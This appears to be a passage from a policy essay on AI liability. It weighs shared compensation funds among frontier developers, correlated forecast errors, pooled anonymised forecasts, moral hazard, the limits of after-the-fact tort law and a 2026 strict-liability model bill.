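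Correlation makes large claims on a fund more likely to arrive in the same year. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of owing $1 billion in a given year, and their shared fund holds $2 billion. If the claims are independent, there is about a 0.9% chance that three or more will arrive in the same year and exceed the fund. Suppose instead that an industry-wide surprise has a 7.2% chance of causing all five claims at once, and that in other years each developer independently has a 3% chance of a claim. Each developer's overall risk is still 10%, but the claims have a correlation of 0.7. They now exceed the fund about 7% of the time, and almost always total $5 billion when they do.

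Nobody has measured how closely frontier developers' forecast errors are correlated. The correlation could well be high, because developers use similar methods and past forecasters mostly erred in the same direction, by underestimating progress. But OpenAI's progress seems to have sped up more than a year before Anthropic's, so the same unexpected speedup may affect developers in different years, which would give a shared fund time to rebuild its reserves.

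Even when forecast errors are correlated, the harm may also be less so, because not every model that turns out more capable than forecast will cause a disaster. But one faulty model can cause thousands of losses. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. CSIS concludes that an insurer covering those businesses in effect has one large customer instead of a thousand small ones. The risk of nuclear accidents is much easier to pool, because reactors are few, in known places and unlikely to fail together.

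### Pooling the forecasts themselves

Developers could also share forecasts without sharing any costs. The EU Code of Practice already lets signatories use aggregate forecasts when they estimate how soon they will reach a new risk tier. In 2026 the European Commission and signatories discussed producing anonymised, aggregated forecasts once or twice a year.

An aggregate would help most in catching a single developer's mistakes. If four developers expected to reach a tier in 10 to 14 months and a fifth expected to take 36, the fifth would have good reason to check its assumptions. A regulator would also learn roughly what the industry expected without any company having to publish its plans. But if all five had overlooked the same new training method, the aggregate would give them false confidence.

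The average can also be the wrong measure for a regulator preparing for a dangerous ability, who needs to know when the first developer will have it rather than when a typical one will. If each of five developers has a 20% chance of reaching a tier within six months, the average is 20%. The chance that at least one of them does is 67% if their results are independent, and 20% if they all succeed or fail together. The aggregate should therefore include the whole range of forecasts and some estimate of how closely the developers' results are linked.

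Anonymity would offer little protection with so few frontier developers. If there were five companies, each could use the published average and its own forecast to work out the average of the other four. Companies might also move their next forecasts toward the published figure, either because they trusted it or because a forecast close to the consensus is easier to defend in court. The forecasts would then agree more closely without being any more accurate. Requiring each company to submit its forecast and reasons before it sees the others' would reduce this problem within a round, but not between rounds.

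The plan seems to have gone no further in public. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, which the European Commission says is meant to help them apply the Code consistently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarises the taskforce's meeting of 17 July. The AI Office and signatories discussed copyright, monitoring models after release, and when a company may cite competitors' unsafe models as a reason to advance its own. The summary does not mention aggregated forecasts, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a decision since.

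### Moral hazard

People who know others will pay for their mistakes may take more risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before the others pay anything. Its owners would then lose as much as they would without a pool. If the others had to pay earlier, the law could treat their money as a loan to the responsible company.

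Friedman adds that moral hazard already exists, because a company that cannot pay for a disaster leaves the victims with the cost. If its competitors had to cover that cost instead, they would have a reason to watch the company closely. They might agree on common safety practices or outside audits, and Friedman suggests exempting such agreements from competition law in case it prevented them.

Sharing the costs of forecast errors would give AI developers a motive to monitor one another, but they would also need the power to do so. Nuclear utilities rarely compete for the same customers, and their joint inspectors can visit any plant. AI developers guard their training methods from one another, so they would probably need an independent inspector with access to every developer.

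### Catastrophes beyond any fund

A shared layer as large as the nuclear one, $15 billion, would cost each of five AI developers $3 billion instead of $158 million. The biggest developers could probably afford that, but the total is small compared with the disasters people fear. It would cover 12% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which Friedman puts at $125 billion, and about 0.1% of the estimated $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States.

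Only a government could pay for much of the rest. Trout and colleagues argue that it would face pressure to do so anyway, so it should agree on terms in advance, such as security requirements or contributions from developers. The design of this support matters. They cite evidence that the US government's support for terrorism insurance, which they describe as a straight subsidy, has encouraged risk-taking, whereas Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit. Even a very large fund would be a poor substitute for preventing mass deaths, because no payment can undo them.

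### Why liability needs rules beforehand

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Ramakrishnan, argues that making developers pay after the fact is inadequate and in some ways perverse. In 2024, Ramakrishnan had called tort law, under which victims sue for compensation, the best way to regulate AI. The new article still defends tort law, especially negligence, but says that highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging and that regulation before harm occurs is urgent.

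Liability discourages developers from investigating their own models, since whatever they find may help someone sue them. This matters more for AI than for most products because the developers hold most of the expertise and evidence. Insurance could discourage them further if discovering a danger raised their premiums. An insurer could reverse this incentive by charging the premium for a dangerous model until tests ruled out the danger.

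The second problem is bankruptcy, because a company has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it can pay. It may even take more risks after a disaster. Suppose a company worth $20 billion expects to owe $30 billion for harm it has already caused. Rushing out a new model would give it a 30% chance of earning $15 billion and a 70% chance of causing another $15 billion of harm. A solvent company that had to pay for that harm would refuse, because it would lose $6 billion on average. But this company's owners will lose their whole stake if they do nothing, and the gamble gives them a 30% chance of keeping $5 billion.

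A shared fund would compensate more victims, but it would not remove this temptation. If the other developers had to pay only once the company was bankrupt, its owners would still have nothing left to lose. The other developers would strongly want to stop the new model, but they or a regulator could do so only if a rule made beforehand gave them the power.

Ramakrishnan suggests making companies pay extra damages if they fail to look for harms, disclose them or hire independent investigators. Directors could also be personally liable if their company caused a catastrophe after failing to take a precaution that a comparable developer had taken. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough, and wants independent experts or officials to have the legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

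### The strict-liability model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a very different proposal for US states to adopt. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had "acted unexpectedly". Developers would therefore be liable for a catastrophe however careful their forecasts had been, but a wrong forecast would bring no liability unless a catastrophe followed.

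The bill would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, although states could change the threshold. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using that much compute in a single training run, so the bill might not cover a company whose models were as dangerous as any other.

Under the bill, frontier developers would share liability only if they had contributed to the same model, for example if one trained it and another improved it. If a company worth $20 billion caused $60 billion of harm with a model it had built alone, victims would go without $40 billion. Under Friedman's scheme, four other developers splitting that shortfall equally would each owe $10 billion.

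The bill includes no insurance requirement, shared fund or cap, and could make insurance harder to buy. To stop developers from passing liability to their customers, it would cancel any contract that required anyone other than a frontier developer to indemnify one for liability under the act. An insurance policy is also a promise to indemnify, so the clause could cancel those policies too. The drafters probably did not mean to ban insurance, and a court might read the clause narrowly. Still, a state that wanted developers to insure themselves or form a mutual should add an explicit exception for insurance.
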